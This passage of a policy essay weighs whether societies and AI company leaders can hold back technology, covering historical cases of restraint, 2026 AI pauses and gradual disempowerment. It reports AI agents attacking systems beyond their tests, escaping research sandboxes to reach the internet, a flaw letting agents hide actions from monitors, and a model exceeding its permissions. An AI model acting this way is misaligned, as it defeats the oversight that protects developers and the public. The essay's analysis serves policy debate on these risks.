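- **Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.** These might have brought forward the coronavirus vaccines by more than a month, but ethics boards rarely allow them.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs and biological weapons only as plausible cases that still need investigation. The researcher Matthijs Maas has compiled a larger collection of about 160 candidates, many also unexamined. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he points out that many people at the time thought some of these technologies were inevitable.

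AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* mainly finds that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them. The nuclear case also suggests that restraint can reinforce itself. Builders who complete few reactors learn little about building them cheaply, so reactors stay expensive and customers order fewer. The same learning effect locks in a winner in Arthur's model, but here it works against the technology.

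AI Impacts' greatest doubt is whether anyone was really tempted to cool the climate. No company could have charged the whole world for a cooler climate, so none gave up a fortune by holding back. The group expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily.

Such lists are biased towards successes because their compilers look for them, by brainstorming and asking colleagues. Twenty cases of restraint would be a success rate of 50 per cent if people had faced 40 tempting technologies, but only 2 per cent if they had faced 1,000, and the list doesn't show how many they faced. A compiler can also mistake a bad product for a tempting one. Airships, which are on AI Impacts' list, may simply have been worse than aeroplanes. Undiscovered cheating also adds false successes. In 1978, before the leak at Sverdlovsk, a compiler might well have counted the Soviet Union among the countries that had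 given up biological weapons.

Other errors have the opposite effect and make restraint look rarer or less significant than it was. People who abandon an idea early leave few records of it, and the technology never improves enough to show what they gave up. Writers who believe in inevitability also choose examples that fit their view. Barnett and colleagues used smuggled machine designs and encryption software, but a list of such failures is no better evidence of the success rate than a list of successes.

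### What the successes share

| Case | Substitute | Producers | Visibility of harm | Ease of checking | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Good for most uses | A few large chemical companies | Only with instruments | Fairly easy | Low |
| Leaded petrol | Good | Few additive makers, many refiners | Low until doctors tested blood | Easy | Low |
| American supersonic airliner | Slower jets | One, with two foreign rivals | High, as noise | Very easy | Low |
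| Human cloning | Partial, such as donated eggs or sperm | None, and few teams with the skill | High in cloned animals | Hard | Very low |
| Biological weapons | Nuclear and other weapons | A few states | Low, because of secrecy | Very hard | Disputed |
| German nuclear power | Coal, gas, wind, imports | Four companies | High after accidents | Very easy | Low |

In the four clearest successes, the technology had little military value and relatively few organisations could supply it. The cases differ on the other conditions. For example, passengers got no substitute for supersonic speed, and the ban on cloning has held although compliance is hard to check. The low military value also fits Dafoe's account of competition between states, because a government risks little by giving up a technology that would not help its enemies.

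However, the Soviet breach could have had several causes. Biological weapons were hard to inspect and possibly useful in war, and a secretive government controlled the laboratories. One failure is not enough to tell which of these mattered. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires inspections. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, although Syria hid some of its weapons and used them. This record suggests that inspection makes a difference, which is also why people who propose treaties on AI worry about verification.

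If each of the five conditions is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them. All six cases also come from about half a century in which the main powers were not at war with one another. This is too little evidence to show how often restraint succeeds or which condition matters most, but it refutes the claim that no technology can be stopped once somebody wants it, because one counterexample is enough.

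### Did anyone change the direction of the whole?

A follower of Ellul could accept all these cases and reply that governments only exchanged one technique for another. Ellul held that techniques create problems which only further techniques can solve, and the history of refrigerants fits this well. Companies replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone. When governments restricted those, companies turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. An amendment to the treaty now limits HFCs, and 164 parties have ratified it, according to Carbon News. Factories also use ozone-destroying feedstock to make some of the replacements. In Eos' *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected*, Luke Western compares this to charging an electric car with power from fossil fuels.

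The number of refrigerators in the world grew while CFCs were being phased out. Countries that switched to unleaded petrol also remained dependent on cars, and UNEP expects another 1.2 billion vehicles on the roads in the coming decades. Germany closed its nuclear reactors but kept generating electricity from other sources.

This describes the results fairly, but it is a poor argument that nobody was steering. Governments corrected the choice of refrigerant three times. They were trying to protect the ozone layer and children's brains, not to reduce the number of fridges or cars.

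The reply is harder to defend when nothing replaced the technology people gave up. Most passengers still cross the Atlantic at about the same speed as in 1970, although engineers have known how to double it for more than half a century. An Ellulian could say that ordinary jets were more efficient because each seat cost less, and this may be why Concorde failed. But it doesn't fully explain the Senate's vote, in which noise was also a factor. Air travel as a whole still kept growing, so the outcome for the larger system is again what an Ellulian would expect.

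Human cloning is a better test of Ellul's view that people who apply techniques accept no moral standard except efficiency. Companies sell cloned dogs for about $50,000 each to owners who want a copy of a pet they loved, and some bereaved parents would presumably pay as much for a cloned child, so the ban on human cloning probably hasn't lasted only because cloning is useless. The same method became a small business for pets, where the law allowed it, but not for people. Safety is part of the reason, since most cloned embryos die, but that is itself a moral reason. The ban is therefore good evidence against Ellul's view of morality, though not against the idea that technology as a whole keeps growing, because so little depended on cloning.

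The American decision to give up biological weapons is similar. The army developed nothing new to replace them, but the country's military power kept growing by other means.

A follower of Ellul who says that the technical system as a whole kept its direction should also say what would count as a change of direction. If only an end to technical growth would count, no treaty on a single product could be evidence against the claim. These six cases cannot support it either, because none of the governments involved was trying to end technical growth.

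## Whether the heads of AI companies can slow AI development

The governments that gave up CFCs or the supersonic airliner risked little, because neither would have given a rival much of an advantage. Advanced AI could give a rival a large advantage in business and in war, so it is harder to hold back. In 2026 several heads of AI companies said that development was going too fast or soon would be, and some stopped part of their companies' work.

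### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy in which it had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A company can pause for a few weeks without losing its lead if it is months ahead, but not if a rival is close behind. But in race models where all competitors know each other's capabilities, the danger is greatest when the leader has a close rival. The new policy therefore releases Anthropic from its promise in the situation where a pause would be most useful.

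Anthropic was nevertheless withholding its Mythos model from general release at the time, from February to June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post that quotes him, calls the remark defensive. Amodei had a reason to make the loss sound large, and nobody outside the company has measured it.

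In June two senior people at Anthropic, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, proposed a coordinated pause. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, under the proposal, AI companies would be able to check that their rivals around the world had stopped, so that nobody could get ahead in secret. The Tech Trenches post had dismissed this as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse. Such a pledge is easy to make. But a company that could slow the field only by acting with its rivals would make the same proposal, so the proposal doesn't show whether Anthropic was sincere.

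### The employees' letter

By late July the US government had held back models from both leading companies. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, which limit the technology companies may supply to foreigners. According to Fortune (2026), officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full release and divide it into restricted tiers. The government could therefore keep a finished model off the market without a new AI safety law. These measures restricted who could use the models but did not stop either company from training its next one.

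On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and rules for deliberately pacing AI development. The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter later had 1,224 signatures, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

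Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. This fits the second and third meanings of "cannot steer", in which a company can slow down alone but would either lose its place or achieve nothing that lasts.

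The employees may have had more power than they used in their letter. In 2023, OpenAI's staff got a dismissed chief executive reinstated within five days by threatening to leave together. The letter's signatories worked for several rival companies, so they could in principle have put the same pressure on all of them at once. Instead, they asked the US government for a way to slow AI development, even though the chief executives among them directed that work themselves.

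### Amodei's three steps

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and, in less serious cases, at Anthropic attacked computer systems outside the tests they were taking. The worst case was a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and the pause affected training for models that OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

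On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model yet. At about the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no AI company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means making an AI system's goals match what people intend.

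Nine days after the release, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His first reason was that AI was helping to build its successors, which had sped up progress since about the summer. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group might be able to take over the whole internet. He thought a pause would have been pointless in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

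His plan has three steps, which need different people to act:

- **One company alone.** Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules. Banks already have government supervisors who work inside them.
- **Rivals together.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Competition law restricts such agreements, so governments may have to grant exemptions.
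- **Governments.** The United States and its allies seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states, and find ways to detect secret breaches.

According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei suggested checkpoints instead of an open-ended halt. If a company's model reached a set level of capability, the company would have to show that the model had certain safety properties before developing it further or releasing it.

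The first step doesn't slow anything down. Evaluators can confirm that a company is keeping a promise to go slowly, but the company has to make the promise first. In September Amodei put limits on speed in the second step, which implies that such limits require rivals to cooperate. Within weeks, however, Anthropic was delaying a model on its own.

### The replies

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace the development of the most advanced AI and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right." He added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that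 neither man endorsed the whole plan.

Altman's promise is some evidence for what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take an interest in the practice. If this works, restraint can help a company compete for staff. But it has worked best for practices that require little sacrifice from rivals, and admitting a few evaluators is a far smaller sacrifice than training models more slowly.

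Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary because each company could act by itself. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he gave Meta's delay as an example. The delay shows that the head of an AI company can postpone a product. But it is weak evidence that separate decisions would be enough, because Meta was not one of the two leading companies, and a delay by a company further back does little to slow the field.

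Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed a slowdown, which would probably have reduced demand for his company's chips. President Trump also opposed one. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His government had held back two companies' models only months earlier, so his refusal shows that he was unwilling more than unable to slow development, at least within the United States. He could answer that an American slowdown would be useless or dangerous if China did not slow down too.

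The first reaction from China was hostile. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had given some grounds for this accusation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted to keep advanced chips from China and said that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. China has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it behind.

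### Eleven days without training

On 20 September OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company used and were able to reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, as The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

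The pause was useful because OpenAI found and fixed real weaknesses, but the company alone decided when it had done enough. In a trial review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, had also found weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its products, but that they had not verified this.

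While training was still suspended, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. Musk thought this kind of restraint was possible. A company that withholds a model loses sales and protects the public from a faulty product, but this need not slow AI research much, because the company can keep using unreleased models internally.

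On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The main American rivals were able to agree on a text within three weeks of Amodei's essay. But the accord is voluntary, and none of these three promises limits the speed of development, so it did not give the companies the way to slow down together that they had said they needed.

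### What the evaluators could see

Anthropic carried out Amodei's first step in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with access like that of employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received computers, office space and much the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. They could publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions to protect customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how the models are built.

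The redactions covered most of the best evidence behind METR's November estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up. thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies in general have not given the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Anyone checking whether a company is keeping to a slower pace needs to know how it trains its models and how quickly its methods are improving. Rivals would pay a great deal for the same information, so the company has a real reason to redact it, not only an excuse. Competition therefore limits even what a company can do alone. Evaluators could show the redacted evidence to a regulator bound to secrecy, though the public would then have to trust the regulator instead of the company.

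### The talks with China

In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, listed the aims of the talks before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November: to avoid misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The aims he listed did not include slowing AI development.

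Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting contained this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Without a written text, neither side has anything definite to check. Trump also told a summit in Shenzhen that people must watch the technology and be careful with it, but he has said that his government opposes anything that would "control or stifle" it.

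A channel for reporting incidents could still be a step towards an agreement on the pace of AI development, since governments that cannot tell each other about an accident are unlikely to let each other's inspectors into their laboratories. But by the end of November, there was no sign that either government had offered to slow down if the other did.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that Anthropic had already postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the delay would last at least six weeks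 and that Amodei would extend it if he was dissatisfied with progress on safety. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

The company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was now moving over 100 more, including some senior team leaders. These moves may slow its research for longer than the six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) similarly said that the announcement amounted to more than a delay.

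Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. The Tech Trenches author says that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. He still believes the company delayed something, because its share prospectus in October mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. He also points out that Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares went on sale. The delayed training run, by contrast, would not have earned money for months.

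Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. It could use the model for safety research immediately. In the same essay, he recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A 14-day wait sets a company back by less than 14 days, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would double the speed of research, two weeks of work with the old model would achieve as much as one week with the new one, so the company would lose seven days. At the same speedup, a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would set it back by 30 to 45 days. If the new model sped up research by only a quarter, the company would lose less than three days in a 14-day wait.

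In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) thinks 14 days is far too short. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where he thinks the only safe course is to stop. He had read Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50, but thinks the second offers to slow only to about 85. Even if six more generations of Claude came between the start of rapid self-improvement and the level of capability he fears, waiting 14 days for each would add at most 84 days.

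The rule would matter more if AI came to do nearly all the research and each generation took only days. With the rule, ten generations that each depended on the one before would then take at least 140 days. Amodei says the rule is meant to prevent this kind of runaway. But like a trading halt on a single stock exchange, the rule doesn't bind anyone else, so OpenAI could carry on.

### What restraint cost

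| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June |
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Past its planned date in October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November |
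| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model |

In these delays, the heads of both companies ordered their staff to stop valuable work, and the staff stopped. So the first meaning of "cannot steer", that no lever exists, does not apply to a company's own work.

The second meaning, that whoever slows down can no longer compete, is harder to judge because the delays were short. On a measure of capability that doubles every four months, a rival that kept going would gain about 6 per cent on a company that stopped for 11 days, and about 27 per cent on one that stopped for six weeks. Neither company stopped completely, so the real losses were probably smaller. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

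There is little sign so far that rivals gained. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began, but it must have trained the model earlier. A delay in training shows only when the finished model is late, which for Anthropic will be some time in 2027. Anthropic held back Mythos for four months and still reached a value of $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

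Investors did not react badly to the November announcement either. The shares had fallen below their original price of $83 the week before, and rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 on the morning of the essay. Part of the rise may have come from index funds that had to buy the stock that day because it was joining their indexes. Investors might have reacted very differently to a delay of a year instead of six weeks, and no company has tried one that long.

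The third meaning best fits the pace of AI as a whole, since each company controls only its own part of the work. None of the delays visibly slowed the field. It is still unknown whether all the companies together could slow it, because they have not yet agreed to any limit on speed.

### Cannot or will not

The heads of AI companies can benefit from saying they are powerless. If competition forces them to continue, they are less to blame for the risks they take. Governments may allow them to make otherwise illegal agreements with rivals, or pass rules that small competitors can hardly afford to follow. A warning that a product is almost too powerful to control also advertises it, and some readers took Amodei's first essay as marketing for the sale of shares.

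Amodei writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, so he does not claim to be powerless. But he also calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", which combines two separate claims, that he could not bring one about and that he would not do so even if he could. thezvi asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. His answer would show how much of his position is due to competition and how much to his own preference for continuing.

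His proposals for a law are better evidence of his intentions than his warnings are. He wants regulators to be able to block the training and internal use of models as well as their release. He also wants states to stay free to make stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they have obeyed the law. All of this would bind Anthropic, which distinguishes him from the carmakers who regretted their SUVs while their trade associations fought binding standards.

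The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 is harder to interpret. It may show how much longer a company can wait when its rivals have to do the same, which is how someone who could slow development only jointly with rivals would explain it. But Anthropic could probably have survived a 30-day wait too, so within that range it had a choice about how long to delay. Even if a new model doubled the speed of research, a 30-day wait would have set Anthropic back only about eight days more than the wait it chose.

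Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that researchers would have to depart from the "default path" if people were to keep control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He directs AI at one of the largest companies building it, so he can change part of that path himself. If Congress considers a waiting period that would apply to every company, he and the other executives will no longer be able to cite American rivals as a reason for not slowing down, though they could still cite foreign ones. The position their lobbyists take on that bill will be better evidence of whether the executives are willing to slow down than anything they wrote in 2026.

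## What changes when AI replaces the people a system depends on

Every system described so far has depended on people who can strike, refuse, quit, vote or stop buying. Dario Amodei could delay a training run because Anthropic's staff carried out his order. OpenAI's board could not make Sam Altman's dismissal last because most of the company's staff threatened to leave.

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and put Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, at the head of a new government. Workers began a general strike, senior civil servants ignored his orders, and officials at the central bank refused to pay him money. He gave up within five days. By Haff's rule of provision, a system that depends on people's work in this way also has to keep most of them alive and able to function.

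A system's dependence on people has never guaranteed them a say in it. After plague killed a third or more of the English in 1348 and 1349, labourers won higher wages and more freedom because landlords were short of workers. Landlords in much of eastern Europe later faced a similar shortage but bound peasants to the land. People who do necessary work can limit their rulers only if they can withhold it together or take it elsewhere.

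### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argued that AI could remove this limit even if it improved only gradually and no AI system ever rebelled. The paper assumes that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but that nothing guarantees this. Some critics think "fairly well" is too generous, because an economy can grow for decades however unequally people share the gains. If they are right, these systems began to drift away from people's interests before AI.

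Kulveit and his co-authors then distinguish two ways people keep these systems serving them. Explicit steering consists of deliberate choices such as votes and purchases. Implicit steering comes from the systems' need for human work. An employer who needs healthy, literate workers gains from clinics and schools even if no voter asks for them, and a government that needs police officers cannot easily give orders that most officers would refuse. Kulveit and his co-authors think people overlook implicit steering because nobody has seen a society without it.

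The next claim is that both kinds of influence weaken when AI does the work. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of gross domestic product, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Wages pay for much of this consumer spending, so people who lose their jobs also lose influence as customers. Companies would then produce more for those who still had money, such as shareholders, governments and other companies.

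Culture could change in a similar way. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that AI will produce much of what people read and watch, and that it may exploit their weaknesses. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, accepts the paper's point that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive to last, and that this constraint would disappear if AI made human labour obsolete. The constraint was always loose. Tobacco, for example, spread around the world even though it killed its users.

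The paper also argues that AI would pursue existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. Facebook's ranking system rewarded angry posts, and some of the company's researchers objected. If a company left the ranking to AI, it might get more comments on posts while hearing fewer objections.

Their last two claims are that drift in one system worsens drift in the others, and that if all the systems drift together, people will end up unable to command resources or influence events. In the worst case, they would be unable to feed themselves.

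### From the economy through the state and back

Drift could spread from the economy to the state through taxes. In 2024, individual income tax and payroll taxes supplied about 84 per cent of US federal revenue, and corporate income tax about 11 per cent. If AI replaced many workers, the government would collect less from wages and depend more on AI companies and their owners. Politicians would have more reason to give those companies quick permits for data centres, and less reason to pay for training workers whom nobody would hire. More data centres would make AI cheaper, and companies would then replace more workers. The government could also replace clerks and police officers with AI, and would then lose staff who could refuse orders, as German civil servants refused Kapp's in 1920.

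*Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the tokens (small pieces of text) that AI models process, compares such a government to a rentier state, one that lives on oil income instead of its citizens' labour. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on health care, subsidies and public jobs. But Saudis do not elect their government, so Saudi Arabia is better evidence that people can live comfortably and still have little say in government.

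Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy. But it was already a democracy before the oil came, and most Norwegians still work and pay tax, so its case tests only part of the argument. Its history supports the advice in *Position* to pass a tax on AI tokens early, while governments still need their citizens. However, a state that relied on this tax would lose revenue whenever people used AI less.

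*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. Interruptions are quite possible. Companies that cut wages also cut their customers' incomes, and a deep recession could stop investors from paying for the next generation of models. Angry voters could also halt AI development, as long as their votes still counted. However, no single company has much reason to avoid cutting wages to protect demand, because its workers make up only a small share of its customers. Owners and governments might also replace some of the lost spending.

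### Richer people with less power

Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of resources and influence shrinks, though they may be getting richer. In absolute disempowerment, they have less than before and may struggle to meet basic needs. The table shows the difference for people who live only on wages, with today's output set to 100.

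| Case | Total output | Labour's share | Labour's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Relative loss only | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| Relative and absolute loss | 300 | 5% | 15 |

Even the middle case could become an absolute loss if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy, because the same income would then buy less.

Many critics reply that people can lose their jobs and still own companies. Out of self-interest, each shareholder will vote against any arrangement that takes away their power. Most shareholders today have little idea what their companies are doing, yet the companies still mostly make money for them. Governments could tax AI to support people who own no shares.

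Kulveit answered that it would be hard to buy a fair share of an economy that was changing so fast. Others who share his concern add that AI could manage property in ways its legal owners no longer understood. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that formal authority could outlast real influence. Similarly, British aristocrats kept their land and their seats in the House of Lords long after industry had overtaken farming, but in 1911 they lost the power to block laws indefinitely, though many of them stayed rich.

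Share ownership would also protect only the people who own shares. According to Federal Reserve figures, the poorer half of American households own about 1 per cent of the country's shares. If shareholders kept control, power would pass to a small group of people, which some critics would call concentration of power rather than the disempowerment of humanity. Kulveit does not think the convincing versions of his argument end with a small group in control. The distinction would matter little to a family with neither wages nor shares, but it matters a good deal for what a government should do.

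Under the stricter test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the loss counts as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. A country whose citizens have lost their jobs but can still change the tax laws does not meet this test.

### Companies without staff

Another objection is that companies can do only what they can persuade people to do. Employees can report crimes, and managers worry about breaking the law too openly. Kulveit's side agrees, but says AI would remove this limit. Critics answer that a company whose AI overcame these limits would be a more familiar case of AI escaping control.

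If a company replaces only some of its staff with AI, the people who remain might still object to an order, but a company run entirely by machines has nobody inside to refuse. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how firms combine people and AI, finds that either outcome is possible. If mixed firms have the advantage, they gradually reduce their human share as AI improves. If firms do better with only people or only machines, the industry splits into two groups, and a small improvement in AI can suddenly eliminate the all-human firms.

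Enforcing the law also relies on insiders. The public learned about Facebook's research on its ranking system because an employee copied internal documents. An AI system might leave better records than a human manager does, but they would help only if inspectors had legal access to them and could understand them.

### AI on the user's side

AI could also help people steer these systems. If everyone had a capable and loyal AI adviser, it could read the contracts and bills that people now ignore, and warn them before they gave away power they wanted to keep. A tenant could get legal help that only the landlord can afford today.

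Kulveit replies that companies and states, rather than individuals, develop and deploy most of the AI systems that matter. An AI system that is loyal to a company serves the public only as far as the company does. Good advice also does not remove competition. An adviser could correctly tell a translator that automation will harm translators as a group, and still tell her to use AI because she will lose her clients if she doesn't.

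*Who's in Charge?* (2026) measured the potential for "situational disempowerment" in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. This occurs when talking to an AI system distorts people's picture of reality, or leads them to make judgements that are not really their own or to act against their values. Following advice does not count by itself. Severe potential appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. A company that trains its models to please users could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse.

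*Who's in Charge?* also suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win because they are faster, and their work departs from what their human members value, important work could drift away from those values even while the people doing it keep their jobs.

### Dependence that is hard to undo

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar loss of control through "apparently sensible decisions" that save time or money. Companies that don't let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that do, so competition pushes managers to adopt it. AI writes emails at first, and later runs departments and supply chains. Once AI sets the pace of business, people need more of it to keep up, which makes the dependence self-reinforcing.

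The next stage is irreversible entanglement, in which people lose the skills to take over again and switching the systems off would destroy their livelihoods. Hendrycks and colleagues expect armed forces to be in the same position, because a force without AI would lose to one that had it. Reversal gets harder as use grows, as it does when a technology becomes locked in.

They compare this to power grids, which nobody can shut down without immense harm. The comparison also shows a gap in their argument, because people may still be able to steer a system they cannot stop. Germany, for example, could not do without its grid but changed which power stations fed it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also denies that dependence must lead to disempowerment.

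The loss of skill is more worrying, since people who cannot judge a system's work cannot correct it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of bowel examinations before they began using AI to help detect them. After that, the doctors found such growths in only 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. The two groups of patients may have differed in other ways, so AI may not have caused the drop.

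### Why companies use work that nobody has checked

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models how oversight fails. It treats the economy as a large set of tasks and compares the cost of doing each task with AI to the cost of checking the result.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c_A | Cost of having an AI agent do a task |
| c_H | Cost of having a person check the result |
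| w | Cost of human labour |
| B | The most a company will pay for checking |
| Δm | Share of tasks that agents can do affordably, minus the share that people can check affordably |
| s_v | Share of tasks that meet both conditions |
| τ | Alignment, or how closely the agents' work follows what people intended, from 0 to 1 |
| X_A | Resources lost to work that is both unchecked and misaligned |

An agent takes over a task when using it costs less than paying a person (c_A < w). If having people check the agent's work also costs less than the company will pay (c_H < B), the task is in what Catalini and colleagues call the Safe Industrial Zone. If checking costs more than that (c_H > B), the task falls into the Runaway Risk Zone, where agents are cheap to use but the company will not pay to have them checked.

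Suppose a company needs software that a human programmer would write without faults for $1,000. An agent would write it for $50, but with a 5 per cent chance of a fault that does $40,000 of damage, of which the company would bear only $5,000. Checking the agent's work costs $600 and finds every fault. On average, the company would pay $300 ($50 + $250) for the agent's work unchecked, $650 for it checked, and $1,000 for the programmer's. Leaving the agent's work unchecked is therefore cheapest for the company, but its average total cost, including damage to others, is $2,050, the highest of the three.

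If the company were fully liable for the damage, its expected cost of unchecked work would rise to $2,050 too, and the company would then pay for the check. In the model, full liability raises B from $250 to $2,000. Better checking tools alone might not be enough, because without full liability, even a $300 check costs more than the $250 it would save the company.

In the model, the total loss is X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a, where L_a is the amount of work done by agents. If τ is 0.9 and s_v is 0.6, the loss is 4 per cent of that work. The total loss grows in proportion to the work agents do unless alignment or checking improves.

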